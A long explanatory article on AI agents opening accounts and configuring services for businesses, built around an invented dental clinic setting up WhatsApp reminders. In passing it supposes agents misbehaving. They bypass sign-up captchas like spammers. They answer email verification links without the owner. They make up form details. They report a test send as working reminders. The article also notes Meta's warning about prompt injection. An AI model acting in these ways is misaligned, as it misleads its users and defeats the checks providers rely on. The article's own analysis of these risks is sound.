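# AI agents that set up other software for businesses: accounts, permissions and human confirmation

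## What it means for an agent to set up software for someone

Before a business can use an online service, someone has to open an account, prove that they control a phone number or a domain name, enter payment details, accept the terms, and create the keys that other programs will use to connect. Until recently, a person did nearly all of this by hand in the service provider's dashboard. Businesses can now hand the work to an AI agent, meaning an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling software tools. Delegated setup means an agent creating or configuring an account or service for a person or business that asked for it.

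Two large providers opened setup to agents in 2026. In April, Cloudflare, which hosts websites and registers domain names, began letting agents open accounts and buy domains through a protocol it designed with the payments company Stripe, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare lets AI agents open accounts, buy domains and ship code* (2026). In September, Meta opened WhatsApp Business setup to agents, as Hale reported in *You can now let AI handle the setup of your Meta WhatsApp* (2026).

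### What counts as delegated setup

Many AI products give advice on setup but leave the work to the user. In May 2026, for example, Meta released an assistant that gives WhatsApp Business developers step-by-step guidance on configuring an app, passing Meta's checks on the business and preparing for app review (Sen and Patel, *Meta AI developer assistant now live for Business Messaging*, 2026). The developer still carries out each step and so has a chance to notice bad advice before acting on it, whereas in delegated setup the agent carries out the steps itself.

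The distinction is between actions, though, and one product can both answer questions and do setup. *Announcing Meta Social Technologies MCP* (Lieberman, 2026) presents a connection that coding agents mostly use to look up documentation, the cause of an error or the status of an existing app. But Meta's general guide to connecting agents also lists managing apps and configuring webhooks (automatic notifications, explained below) among the available functions. An agent that finds out why notifications are failing is answering a question, but it is doing setup if it then changes the address they go to.

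Using a service that already works is different from setting it up. Meta Business Agent, one of the products in Meta's *About the WhatsApp Business Platform*, talks with a firm's customers on WhatsApp. It can give a customer a wrong answer, but somebody had to create the account and connect the number before it could answer anyone.

Programmers automated setup long before agents existed. The procedure in Meta's *Registering business phone numbers* has four steps: create the number in the account, request a verification code, submit the code, and register the number. A developer can put these in a script and run it for hundreds of numbers. The script makes the same requests in the same order each time, because its author fixed the steps in advance. If a number already has two-step verification switched on, registration requires the existing six-digit PIN, and a script whose author didn't anticipate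 this will fail. An agent can read the error, look up the cause and ask the owner for the PIN. But because an agent chooses its own steps, it can also choose the wrong account or too powerful a role, and no programmer will have reviewed that choice beforehand.

### A dental clinic that wants to send reminders

Consider a small dental clinic with two dentists, a receptionist and no technical staff. The owner asks an agent to arrange for patients to get a WhatsApp reminder the day before each appointment. The clinic is invented, but its shopping list comes from Meta's requirements. When the agent has finished, the clinic must have:

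- An account. On Meta's platform this is really four linked records: a business portfolio that holds everything else, a WhatsApp account for the phone number and display name, a Messaging account for templates and billing, and an app through which software connects.
- A verified phone number. Meta sends a code to the number by text or voice call, so somebody at the clinic has to read it out or type it in, unless the agent can receive the clinic's calls and texts.
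- A key that lets the clinic's booking software send messages without a person signing in each time.
- A message template. A business can write freely to a WhatsApp user only during a "customer service window" of 24 hours, which opens when that user writes to the business. Outside it, Meta allows only templates, which are messages composed in advance and which Meta generally has to approve. Most reminders will fall outside the window.
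- A webhook, so that the clinic's software receives patients' replies.
- A payment method.

A successful test message doesn't prove that all of this is in place. Meta automatically creates a test account and a test number for new developers, and these can send template messages with no payment method on file. An agent could run a successful test and report that reminders are working when the clinic still can't send one to a real patient. Meta's new WhatsApp server for agents lets an agent check for a missing payment method, according to Mint's *Meta launches WhatsApp Business Tools MCP to let AI agents handle setup*.

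### The technical parts

The agent needs a way to act on Meta's systems. An API is an interface that one program uses to send requests to another. To add the clinic's number, a program sends Meta's API the country code, the number and the display name, and gets back an identifier for its next request. A programmer normally reads the documentation and writes these requests in advance. An MCP server is a program that offers a provider's functions to agents as tools, using a standard called the Model Context Protocol. When the clinic's agent connects to one, it receives a list of tools with descriptions, which might include one for adding a phone number and another for drafting a template.

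The agent also needs permission. OAuth is the common standard for letting one application act in another without giving it the user's password. The clinic's owner signs in to Meta and, on a consent screen, selects the apps the agent may access. The permission's scope determines which actions the agent may take in those apps. Meta's MCP servers have two scopes, Read and Manage. The clinic's agent could check an app's settings with Read but would need Manage to change them, so setup nearly always requires Manage. Meta warns that instructions hidden in material an agent reads can lead it to use whatever scope it holds, a problem known as prompt injection.

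A credential is a key or token that lets whoever holds it act on a service. The clinic's booking software will include an access token, a long string of letters and digits, in every request to send a reminder. Meta's system checks what the user named by the token may do, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. Tokens also have scopes, and WhatsApp's are finer than Read and Manage. Meta's *Permissions* lists one permission that covers templates, phone numbers and analytics, among other things, and a separate one for sending and receiving messages.

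The last piece is a webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends data when something happens. When a patient answers a reminder with "Can I come on Thursday instead?", Meta's servers send the text, with the patient's name and phone number, to the address on file for the clinic. According to Meta's *WhatsApp webhooks*, webhooks also send delivery reports and changes to the account's status. If the agent enters the wrong address, reminders will still go out, but the clinic's software won't receive the replies. If the address belongs to someone else, that person will receive the patients' messages and contact details.

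### Four properties that change the risk

Most of what agents do for businesses, such as drafting a letter or summarising a spreadsheet, produces something a person can read and throw away. Setting up software differs in four ways, all of which apply to the clinic's reminders.

What the agent sets up stays in place after the session ends, so its choices can cause problems later. For example, Meta offers access tokens that never expire and tokens that last 60 days. Meta's *Install Apps, Generate, Refresh, and Revoke Tokens* suggests the permanent kind for businesses that "can tolerate the risk of leaked access tokens". A permanent token works for anyone who copies it until somebody revokes it. A 60-day token stops working if nobody refreshes it, and patients then stop getting reminders at a time when nobody at the clinic is thinking about setup. If the clinic's number has no PIN, the six digits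 the agent sends at registration become its PIN, and the clinic won't know it unless the agent passes it on. Meta lets the owner change the PIN, so this is easy to fix once somebody notices.

Setup also creates new access, which we can call acquired authority. The owner gave the agent permission to configure WhatsApp, and the setup created a "system user", Meta's term for an identity that represents a piece of software, with its own token. How much the token can reach depends on the role chosen for the system user in a menu. According to Meta's *Access Tokens Guide*, an admin system user has full access by default to every WhatsApp and Messaging account that the business portfolio owns or that others have shared with it. An employee system user can reach only the accounts that someone grants it. If the owner keeps a second practice in the same portfolio, an admin token made for the first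 clinic's reminders will also reach the second clinic's account. The owner couldn't tell this from the reminders, because they arrive with either kind of token.

Other steps commit the clinic legally or financially. Meta regards both the user and "the agent acting on your behalf" as bound by its Platform Terms, and makes the user responsible for the agent's compliance. Adding a payment method lets Meta charge for messages, and the charge depends partly on their wording. According to Meta's *Template categorization*, WhatsApp sorts message templates into categories for pricing. Meta also requires a business to obtain each user's opt-in before sending template messages, and the request must make the business's name and intent clear. An agent can't get that opt-in through a tool call, because somebody has to have asked the patients. If nobody has, the agent could complete every technical step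 correctly and still put the clinic in breach of Meta's terms with the first reminder.

Finally, neither the clinic nor the agent's maker controls the system, because it belongs to another company. If the agent adds a line about a discount on tooth whitening to a reminder meant to be a "utility" template, Meta automatically moves the template into the marketing category. According to Meta's *template_category_update webhook reference*, Meta's automated process can also recategorise a template that is already in use, and it sends notice of the change by webhook. A clinic whose software doesn't receive or pass on these notices may learn of the change late, perhaps from its bill. The setup procedure changes too. Meta will withdraw version 2 of Embedded Signup, its ready-made sign-up flow, on 15 October 2026, and an agent relying on older instructions could build on it only days before then.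 The clinic could restore last week's backup if the system were on its own server, but on Meta's it can undo a change only if Meta provides a way to do so.

### Why a business would delegate setup anyway

The work is scattered across several tools. A person following Meta's *WhatsApp Cloud API Get Started* registers as a developer, creates an app in one dashboard, connects an account on another page, sets up a webhook on a separate server, creates a system user and a token in the business settings, and pastes the token into a terminal command. Templates can be managed in yet another web application. Sen and Patel, who work at Meta, call the process "complex and time-consuming", and their colleague Lieberman complains that searching documentation and checking dashboards pulls developers away from their code. All three were announcing products meant to help, so they had a reason to dwell on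 the difficulty, but the steps in Meta's guide also show how scattered the work is.

People also misconfigure software, and could easily do so here. In Meta's business settings, someone has to grant a new system user access to the WhatsApp account and the Messaging account separately. (Through the API, granting access to the Messaging account covers both for now, but Meta advises developers not to rely on this.) If a person grants only one, requests made with the resulting token fail with error code 200, which is also the HTTP status code for success. Following the instructions carefully prevents only some mistakes. The beginner's steps include giving the system user full control of the WhatsApp account and generating a permanent token, so a receptionist who follows them exactly will create a powerful token that never expires. These examples don't show how often people make such mistakes,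 or whether agents make fewer. They do suggest comparing the clinic's agent with a receptionist working through a guide between phone calls, because the clinic has no trained administrator.

Many firms of this size are in the same position. They can hire a specialist, but that also means handing over access. Meta, for example, issues its partners "business tokens" that let their software act on a customer's account without anyone signing in again. Otherwise the owner does the work herself one evening, or the clinic goes without reminders and accepts the missed appointments.

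Meta describes its WhatsApp server as a tool for development and testing and is releasing it in stages, Mint reports. But the server works with ChatGPT and Claude, which many people who have never written a program use. A business owner with no technical staff has the most to gain from having an agent set up software, but is also poorly placed to tell whether the agent chose "admin" when "employee" would have been enough.

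## How an agent opens and configures an account

When a person signs up for a service by hand, the provider learns something about them from steps such as clicking a link in an email, entering a code from their phone and typing in a card number. An agent can fill in the same fields, but the provider then knows much less about who is behind the request. A provider that wants agents to do setup has to get evidence about the customer another way and decide which steps customers must still complete themselves.

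Providers handle this differently. Meta relies on a login that the owner already has. Cloudflare relies on another company, Stripe, which knows the customer, to vouch for them. Cloudinary, which stores and delivers images and video for websites, gives the agent an account first and lets the owner claim it by email afterwards. If a provider offers none of these options, the agent can still try the ordinary sign-up page in a web browser, though the page may have defences against bots. The dental clinic could need all four methods for one project, because it could use WhatsApp for the reminders, a hosting company for the address that receives the replies, a storage service for photographs on a booking page, and perhaps a small software firm that has no sign-up method for agents.

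### Meta: an agent inside the owner's login

Meta announced its server for WhatsApp setup, the WhatsApp Business Tools MCP, on 15 September 2026. To use one of Meta's MCP servers, the clinic's owner opens the settings of an AI application such as Claude or ChatGPT, adds the server's web address, signs in, and goes through the consent screen. Meta suggests then asking the agent what tools it has, to check that the connection works.

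For the WhatsApp server, the owner signs in through Facebook Login for Business and grants specific permissions there, Mint reports. This is a version of Facebook's login for software that works on a company's behalf. Some of the tokens it issues contain an ID for the client business, which the software uses when it makes requests, according to Meta's *Facebook Login for Business*. Mint doesn't say whether the WhatsApp server uses these tokens. The owner can cut off an app by removing it under "Business Integrations" in her Facebook settings, which invalidates the app's user access tokens.

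Before any tool runs, according to a statement by Lieberman that Hale quotes, the server confirms that the user is an administrator of the app, works out which business the app belongs to, and verifies that the business has signed the terms of service. A receptionist with an ordinary login can't use an agent to change an app that she has no right to change herself. Meta runs the server on its own machines, so an agent can't skip the checks, even if it makes a mistake or someone has manipulated it. But the checks can't catch every error. If the owner runs two practices and selects the wrong app on the consent screen, she will still pass the checks, because she is an administrator of both apps.

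The server checks for an app and a business attached to it, so both apparently have to exist already. Signing in to Meta's companion server for developers similarly requires an existing Meta developer account, according to PPC Land's *meta launches developer tools mcp cutting dashboard logins to zero*. An owner who has never visited Meta's developer site would probably have to register there and create an app before the agent could start.

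After that, the agent can work through most of the clinic's list. Mint gives the fullest account of the functions, and Meta's ordinary registration procedure fills in some of what happens underneath:

1. The agent creates the WhatsApp Business account that will hold the phone number.
2. It adds the clinic's number and requests the verification code. Someone or something has to send that code back to Meta.
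3. It registers the number with the Cloud API, the interface through which the booking software will later send reminders. If the number already has a PIN, the agent has to get it from the owner.
4. It writes the message template. The owner describes the reminder in ordinary words, and the agent submits a draft and reports whether Meta has approved it.
5. It configures the webhook, which takes two settings. The callback URL is the address that receives the data, and the field subscriptions select which kinds of event Meta will report. A clinic that subscribes only to incoming messages will get its patients' replies, but it won't hear when Meta moves the reminder into a different pricing category.
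6. It sends a test message and checks that the webhook works.

Press accounts differ on how much of this the agent does alone. Hale writes that the AI can create accounts and verify numbers, while Mint describes users doing these things with the tool's help. For most steps this is only a difference in wording, but it matters for the verification code, and neither account specifies who enters it. Ammon News' *Meta now lets AI agents handle the boring parts of WhatsApp Business* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch report, also lists verifying the number among the agent's jobs without explaining how. The clinic's number may well be the reception landline, in which case somebody has to answer Meta's automated call and pass on the code.

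The news reports are also vague about the terms of service. Ammon News says the agent is "checking" them, while Mint says users "review" them. Lieberman's statement says the server verifies a signature before any tool runs. If so, a person presumably signs first and the agent only checks whether they have.

The three reports don't fully cover two items on the clinic's list. The agent can detect that there is no payment method, or that Meta hasn't yet verified the business, but none of the reports says it can fix either problem. They also don't mention the long-lived token that the booking software needs to send reminders when nobody is signed in. The agent's own access comes from the owner's login and doesn't supply this token. Hale and Ammon News both end their lists with "and more", so the server may provide one. If it doesn't, the owner will finish the setup in the dashboard menu where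 she has to choose between an admin and an employee system user.

When Meta released the companion server at the end of June, a developer could ask for help setting up WhatsApp for a business and get back the API endpoints, the permissions required and sample code, as Lieberman described. The developer then had to write and run the program. PPC Land reported at the time that the server could read an app's configuration and, "in one narrow case", modify it. Less than three months later, an agent connected to the WhatsApp server could make the changes itself. According to Mint, Meta recommends using the two servers together, with the companion server for documentation and errors.

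Mint also describes some safeguards that apply while the agent works. Meta records all tool calls. The agent reads data with the user's own access, so it can't see anything she couldn't. Changes to settings require an authenticated user, but a user who signed in an hour ago is still authenticated when she has gone to see a patient. Nothing in Mint's account suggests that Meta asks her to approve each change. The log would let someone reconstruct what the agent did, provided that the clinic can get to it and knows to look.

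Meta says the server is for development and testing, not for sending messages at scale. That limit wouldn't affect the clinic, because its booking software sends the reminders. The clinic could do a fair amount of testing without its real number. According to setup instructions from the software vendor Veryfront, Meta's free test number can send to up to five verified recipients, enough for the two dentists, the receptionist and the owner. But reminders to patients need the real number, and its registration is real even if an agent registers it during a test.

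### Cloudflare and Stripe: another company vouches for the user

The webhook in step 5 needs a web address, which the clinic may not have. If the clinic's booking software can't receive WhatsApp messages, the agent has to put a small program online that can, which requires an account with a hosting company and possibly a domain name. Meta's method uses the owner's existing login, so it won't work for this if the owner has no hosting account.

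Cloudflare and Stripe designed a way for an agent to open a Cloudflare account through the owner's Stripe login. The owner, or someone helping her, installs Stripe's command-line tool, which people and agents operate by typing commands, and an add-on called Stripe Projects. She logs in to Stripe, starts a project and tells her agent what she wants. In the demonstration that Cloudflare (2026) describes, the agent starts without a Cloudflare account and ends with one, along with an API token, a new domain name and a working application on that domain. Nobody had connected the agent to an MCP server beforehand. It used Stripe's tool to find and order the services, and the API token to send its own requests to Cloudflare and deploy the application.

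The protocol has three parts, the first of which Cloudflare calls discovery. The agent runs a command and gets back a machine-readable list of services from Cloudflare and other providers. It chooses from the list based on the user's request and what it knows of her preferences. Cloudflare calls the full range "arguably overwhelming to humans" and presents it as an advantage that the user doesn't need to know which company offers what, or to give any input. This is convenient for a clinic with no technical staff, but the agent may decide which company the clinic becomes a customer of, and the owner may never learn that there was a choice.

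Authorization comes next, when the agent enters a second command naming the service to set up, such as a domain registration. Stripe then tells Cloudflare who the user is, based on her Stripe login, and Cloudflare looks for an account under the same email address. The next step depends on whether it finds one.

- If there is no account, Cloudflare creates one on the spot and sends credentials back to Stripe's tool. The tool stores them securely and makes them available to the agent for its requests to Cloudflare. Nobody fills in a sign-up form or copies a token from a dashboard, though a person must accept Cloudflare's terms.
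- If there is an account, the owner goes through an ordinary OAuth flow. She has to grant Stripe's tool access before the agent can create anything in the account.

There is a good reason to treat existing and new accounts differently, since an existing account may contain the clinic's live website, which an agent with access could break, while a new account is empty. But the agent already holds a token for the new account and is about to put the clinic's domain and message-handling program there. The owner of an existing account can see the agent's request and refuse it, whereas an owner who is new to Cloudflare, and knows less about the service, has no such chance apart from accepting the terms.

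Matching by email address can also go wrong when the business's existing account is under someone else's address. Suppose a web designer set up the clinic's site on Cloudflare years ago using his own email. Cloudflare will find no account under the owner's email and will create a new one, so the owner will have two accounts to keep track of and may not know about either. The agent can put the new program in the new account, but the clinic's existing domain will still be in the designer's account, where the agent can't change its settings.

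The reliability of Stripe's attestation depends on what Stripe knows about the user. If the clinic has taken card payments through Stripe for years, Stripe probably has good evidence that the business exists and who runs it. A Stripe login created yesterday may prove little beyond control of an email address. Cloudflare's announcement describes Stripe as attesting to the user's identity and doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

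When the agent orders something that costs money, Stripe adds a payment token to the request. Cloudflare can use the token to bill the customer for a purchase, a subscription or metered use. The agent never receives the card number, so it can't leak the number if someone tricks it. If the owner has no payment method on file with Stripe, the agent asks her to add one, so she may need to step in for the first purchase but not for later ones.

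Stripe also limits what the agent can spend, by default to 100 US dollars a month with any one provider. Cloudflare introduces the limit with the example of an agent that buys dozens of domains, and it should work well in that case. If a domain cost ten dollars, the agent could buy ten in a month before the limit stopped it, and spending that 100 dollars would be an annoyance for a small clinic. But because the limit applies to each provider separately, an agent that used four providers could spend 400 dollars a month without exceeding any limit.

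A spending limit also doesn't prevent cheap mistakes. An agent that registers the clinic's name with a letter missing will spend well under 100 dollars, and the clinic may print the wrong address on its appointment cards. The cost of a metered service depends on how much people use it after the agent has finished, and the announcement doesn't say what happens to a running service when its bill reaches the limit. If the service stops, patients' replies may stop arriving. Customers can raise the limit, and Cloudflare suggests setting up budget alerts when they do. If an alert only notifies the customer, as the name implies, it is a weaker protection than a limit because somebody has to read it and act.

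Any platform whose users sign in can take Stripe's place as the intermediary, a role Cloudflare calls the "Orchestrator". With one API call, the platform has Cloudflare create an account for a user and gets back a token to act on the user's behalf. Cloudflare is openly courting the makers of coding agents, arguing that they don't want to send their users through "a maze of authorization flows". If one accepts, the same company will make the agent and vouch for the user. Stripe is somewhat independent of the agent and has a payments business to protect, whereas a company mainly interested in getting its users' projects online has more reason to keep its identity checks light.

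Cloudflare can play the same role itself. It worked with PlanetScale, a database company, to let Cloudflare customers create PlanetScale databases and pay for them with their existing payment method. That work began well before the new protocol existed. Cloudflare says engineers had to build each such arrangement separately, and it hopes a common protocol will end this. The protocol combines the existing standards OAuth, OpenID Connect (which passes a signed-in user's identity from one site to another) and payment tokens. At its launch in April, Stripe Projects was in open beta and Cloudflare had no formal specification. Cloudflare promised to work with Stripe on a "more official specification soon" and invited interested platforms to email it.

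### Cloudinary: the agent opens the account and the owner claims it

Both methods so far depend on a company that already knows the owner, but Cloudinary's account-creation service for agents does not. It accepts requests from anyone, with no login or key, on the reasoning that an agent opening an account can't have credentials for it yet.

Suppose the agent needs to store staff photographs for the clinic's booking page. According to Cloudinary's *Agent account creation API*, it sends a single request that must include the owner's email address, the software framework the agent runs on, the AI model it uses, and its reason for opening the account (in no more than 300 characters). It can also list the programming tools it plans to use, and Cloudinary will tailor its instructions to them.

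Cloudinary immediately creates an account on its free plan. The reply contains the account's identifiers, an API key with its secret, and written guidance on the agent's next steps. Cloudinary advises users to have the agent save the secret in a local file and keep it out of the chat.

At the same time, Cloudinary emails the address in the request. The owner opens the email, clicks a button and chooses a password, which verifies the address and lets her sign in. Cloudinary disables any account that isn't verified within 24 hours of its creation. The agent has the key from the start, but can't use it until the owner has verified the address.

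This arrangement reverses the usual order, because the service issues the credential before it has evidence about the customer, which comes when she clicks a link in her email. The other details in the request are weak evidence because the agent supplies them about itself. Cloudinary's documentation limits their length but doesn't mention checking whether they are true.

If the agent gets one letter of the email address wrong, it may send the invitation to a stranger. Most strangers will ignore it, and the account will lapse the next day. But a stranger who clicks the button and sets a password will own the account, and the agent will upload the clinic's photographs to it even though the clinic can't sign in. The agent would see nothing unusual, because the key would start working as expected.

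The same weakness would let a stranger request an account with the clinic's email address without the owner asking. If she takes the resulting email for part of her own project and sets a password, the stranger will have a working key to an account that she believes is hers alone. The harm is small while the account is new, free and empty, and grows only if she starts keeping things there. An owner who has just asked an agent to set up several services is the most likely to click, because she is expecting such emails.

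Cloudinary says that email verification keeps a person in control of the account, which is true as long as the agent can't read the owner's email. Many people now let agents sort or answer their email, and an agent with that access could follow the verification link and choose the password itself. Cloudinary would have little way to tell whether the owner or the agent had done this. The verification code for WhatsApp has a similar weakness, but a business is more likely to have given an agent access to its inbox than to its reception telephone.

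Cloudinary also differs from Cloudflare in how it treats existing customers. If the email address already belongs to an account, the request fails with an error, and the agent gets neither a second account nor access to the existing one. The owner then has to connect the agent another way, such as through Cloudinary's own MCP servers. This is less convenient than Cloudflare's OAuth screen, but a service that anyone can call should not hand out keys to accounts that already contain something.

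### The ordinary sign-up page

Most companies have no sign-up method made for agents. An agent can still open the sign-up page in a web browser, read it from a screenshot or the page's underlying code, and click and type as a person would. For the clinic, this may be the only way to get an account with the small software firm. This method also has the most obstacles, many of which the provider put there on purpose.

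Companies that give away free accounts attract people who automate sign-ups to get thousands of them, which they use to send spam, use up free trials or host fraudulent pages. Companies usually try to detect this automation with puzzles that are supposed to be hard for software, codes sent to a phone, limits on how many accounts can come from one internet connection, and hidden checks on how the browser behaves. The clinic's agent is also automated. It is opening one account for a real business, but the sign-up page can't reliably distinguish it from a program opening ten thousand.

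Cloudinary's error list shows that even a provider that invites agents to open accounts guards against abuse. Cloudinary rejects email addresses from disposable services, and it tells an agent to come back later when too many requests arrive from one internet address. Separate abuse controls can block a request outright, with a message that Cloudinary keeps "intentionally generic". A detailed message would presumably teach abusers what to change, but the generic one leaves an honest agent unable to tell its user what went wrong. The limit per internet address could also affect agents that run in a large company's data centre, if many of them send requests from the same few addresses.

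A provider that never planned for agents has even less reason to let them through. Blocking an agent turns away one customer, who can still sign up by hand, while a lenient sign-up page may let in a great many accounts that the provider has to find and delete. An agent that meets a puzzle or a phone code should hand the browser back to the owner. If it tries to get round the puzzle, it is doing what spammers do, possibly in breach of the provider's terms, and may get the clinic's new account closed.

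In an OAuth flow, the owner can give an agent limited access and take it back later. If the agent instead chooses a password on a sign-up page, it has access to the whole account, including the settings for billing and for adding other users. The owner can change the password afterwards. An agent that works in a browser where the owner has already signed in doesn't need the password, but it can generally do whatever the owner could do in that session.

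The agent is also reading pages designed for people. A sign-up page may have a pre-ticked box for a marketing newsletter or a paid plan highlighted as the default, and an agent may overlook these just as a person may. An agent that requests a domain through Stripe's tool avoids pre-ticked boxes because it names the service it wants. Meta says that it writes the tool descriptions and error responses on its MCP servers for language models to interpret, and that this reduces failed calls, though it gives no figures.

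### How the routes compare

The table lists Cloudflare twice because the process is different for owners who already have an account there. The browser sign-up row describes the usual case, since each site sets its own rules.

| Route | Evidence of who the user is | What a person must do | Who holds the credential | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's WhatsApp server | An existing Meta login with administrator rights over the app | Sign in, select apps, sign the terms, and supply the phone code unless the agent can receive it | The AI application has access through the owner's login, which she can revoke | Mint and Hale mention none |
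| Cloudflare through Stripe, new customer | Stripe's word, based on the user's Stripe login | Log in to Stripe, accept Cloudflare's terms, and add a payment method if there is none | Stripe's tool stores it and the agent can use it | 100 dollars a month per provider by default |
| Cloudflare through Stripe, existing customer | Stripe's word and the owner's consent in her Cloudflare account | Log in to Stripe, approve the OAuth request, and add a payment method if there is none | Stripe's tool, with the access that the owner granted | 100 dollars a month per provider by default |
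| Cloudinary | None at first, then control of the mailbox | Click the link in the email and set a password within 24 hours | The agent has the key and secret, and the owner has the password | Free plan, with no payment details in the request |
| Sign-up page in a browser | Whatever the page asks for, often an email address or phone number | Usually solve any puzzle and supply any code | Whoever knows the password, which may be both the agent and the owner | Whatever the provider or the card issuer imposes |

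## Verification, terms of service and legal responsibility

When the clinic's owner signs up for a service herself, the provider learns several things at once. She has the phone in her hand, gives her own name, knows the clinic's registered address and evidently has some reason to be filling in the form. If an agent fills it in, the provider can't assume that any one of these comes with the others. It needs separate evidence of four facts:

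- Control of a phone number or email address. The usual evidence is a code or a link, and most of its value survives. An agent that enters the right code must have got it from someone, or something, with access to the clinic's phone. But a receptionist who reads out a code at least learns that someone is registering the number. An agent that reads the code itself can finish the step without anyone at the clinic noticing.
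- The identity of a person. A name in a form was never good evidence, because anyone could type someone else's. A provider that needs to know has to ask for an identity document or rely on a company that has already checked one. That was true before agents and still is.
- The existence of a business. The evidence is an entry in a public register, which is the same whoever submits the form, so this fact survives best.
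- A person's authority to act for that business. The clinic can be real while the applicant is a former employee with a grudge. Providers have always had weak evidence of authority, and agents make it weaker.

Meta's business verification covers the last two facts together. According to ChatArchitect's *Business information and verification*, a copy of Meta's help text, the business needs a registration with local authorities and an official phone number or mailing address. The applicant then shows authority by receiving a code at the business's phone number or email address, or by verifying its domain. Meta thus treats control of the phone, email or domain as evidence of authority. This works fairly well for people, because the person who answers a company's phone usually works there. But if an agent can read the clinic's inbox, the check has the same weakness as Cloudinary's emailed link.

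Meta also uses documents as evidence. *Standard Business Verification*, a guide from 360dialog, a company that connects businesses to WhatsApp, warns that an authorised representative of the business must upload them, and that partners and technology providers may not. The warning doesn't mention AI agents. Meta would find the rule hard to enforce against an agent working in a browser where the owner has signed in, because the agent would look like the owner. The new WhatsApp server seems to avoid the problem for now, because according to Mint the agent only reports that verification is missing, and Meta's *Business Verification* sends the user to the Business Manager dashboard to complete it.

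The clinic may never need to verify its business with Meta. WOZTELL's *Meta Business Verification*, another vendor's guide, gives a limit of 250 customers a day for conversations started by an unverified business, and 2,000 after verification. Two dentists won't see 250 patients in a day, so the clinic could send reminders for years while Meta knew little more than a phone number and a Facebook login. The main drawback would be that patients don't see an unverified business's display name in the chat, and a reminder from a bare phone number looks a lot like a scam.

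### Why providers check, and what cheap sign-up changes

Providers check customers to keep out spammers and fraudsters who automate sign-ups, and some are also legally required to do so. Banks and payment companies must identify their customers to prevent money laundering, a process known as "know your customer", and sanctions laws forbid companies to deal with listed people and organisations. A code sent to a phone does little to meet these duties, which require the provider to know who the customer is. It is more useful against spam, where the aim is mainly to make each account take some money or effort to create.

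Much of that cost used to be human labor. As a hypothetical example, suppose a spammer earns 20 cents from an account before the provider closes it. If he pays someone six dollars an hour and each sign-up takes five minutes, an account costs him 50 cents and he loses money. If an agent can do it for five cents, he makes 15 cents on every account and will open as many as he can. A tedious form can therefore deter spammers even if the provider never intended it to. Agents make signing up cheaper for honest and dishonest customers alike, so checks that require something scarce, such as a phone number that costs money to rent or an entry in a company register, should remain more effective than checks that rely on tedium.

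There is little independent evidence about how much of this is already happening. Help Net Security's *Sumsub’s AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity* reports a claim by Sumsub that "multi-step, coordinated attacks" rose by 180% worldwide in 2025, which would mean they nearly tripled. But the figure comes with no starting number and doesn't separate attacks that used AI agents from attacks that didn't. Sumsub also sells identity checks, so it has an interest in a high figure. The rise might reflect more automated fraud, better detection or a change in Sumsub's customers.

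An honest agent can also give a provider false information. Language models sometimes produce a plausible answer when they lack the real one, and a compulsory form field makes this more likely. If the form requires the clinic's registration number and the owner is busy with a patient, the agent should stop and ask her, but it might make one up. 360dialog advises businesses to make sure that the name, address and phone number on their website, and the name in their documents, match the details they give Meta. An agent that guesses at the clinic's legal name could cause a mismatch that the owner then has to correct. Meta also warns against giving false or misleading information during verification, according to ChatArchitect's copy of its help text, and an owner might have trouble persuading Meta that her agent had invented it.

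Neither Sumsub's announcement nor those of its competitors give a rate for invented details. A rate would be useful because invented details need a different remedy from fraud. The provider would have to check the registration number against the register while the agent is still working, and return an error that tells the agent to ask its user. Better proof of the owner's identity wouldn't help, since the owner is genuine and only the number is false.

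### Tying an agent to a person

Several companies now sell "know your agent" services, named after the checks that banks make on customers. The Paypers reports that, according to the fraud-prevention company SEON, many businesses treat a customer's agent as an attack and turn the customer away. Agents often run in cloud browsers from data-centre addresses and move faster than people, so older rules against bots catch them. SEON offers to recognise agents, including those that don't identify themselves, from browser, device and behaviour signals. Businesses need this detection partly because their customers' agents often use someone else's identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 21.9% for organisations that give agents their own identity. The rest run them on shared keys or on credentials made for people.

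Sumsub's service also starts by detecting automation and estimating its risk, then tries to link the agent to a verified person. In riskier cases it can require a liveness check, in which the person typically looks into a camera so that software can tell a live face from a photograph or a generated video. Sumsub lists onboarding, changes to who controls an account, and high-value payouts as occasions for this check. SEON gives the example of a bank that lets an agent look up a balance without involving the customer, but asks for more proof of identity when the agent attempts an unusually large withdrawal.

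The extra checks might be rare in everyday use, as the bank example suggests, but they could be common in delegated setup, which mostly consists of opening accounts and deciding who controls them. A provider that followed Sumsub's list could ask the clinic's owner to look into a camera several times in an afternoon. The check shows that a live person is present and, if the provider has an identity document to compare, who that person is. It doesn't show that the person has authority to sign for the clinic, so the receptionist would pass it as easily as the owner.

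South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for a service to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted specific actions. The user signs in with an identity provider such as Google, which issues a token that identifies her. A second token describes the agent, and a third, the delegation token, connects the two and states what the agent may do. Cryptographic signatures let the service check that nobody has altered the tokens.

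For the clinic, this would be better than a login alone, because the agent could show a hosting company that a particular dentist had authorised it to register one domain, and the company could refuse to register a second. The design builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, which many providers already use, and Cloudflare's arrangement with Stripe already supplies the part that identifies the user.

How much the tokens prove depends on the identity at the start of the chain. South and colleagues allow a link to an email account or to a stronger digital identity. With an email account, the service gets signed proof only that someone with access to the mailbox, possibly another agent, delegated the task. A large employer could provide stronger proof by issuing its own identities to staff, so that an agent's token would also show the person's position in the company. A clinic with three staff is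 unlikely to run such a system, so its provider would still have to find other evidence of authority.

### Signed requests

A website also needs a way to check whether a request comes from the agent service it appears to come from. Many agents name themselves in the User-Agent header, a line of text sent with each web request. Meta's *llms.txt for developers.facebook.com* asks agents that use its advertising interface to give their name and version there, recommends naming the AI model, and tells them not to impersonate other agents. But anyone can write anything in the header, so Meta is relying on agents to comply voluntarily.

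Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, replaces the unsigned name with a signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current draft. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the request. The operator can change its keys without losing its reputation, because the website identifies it by the address and not the key.

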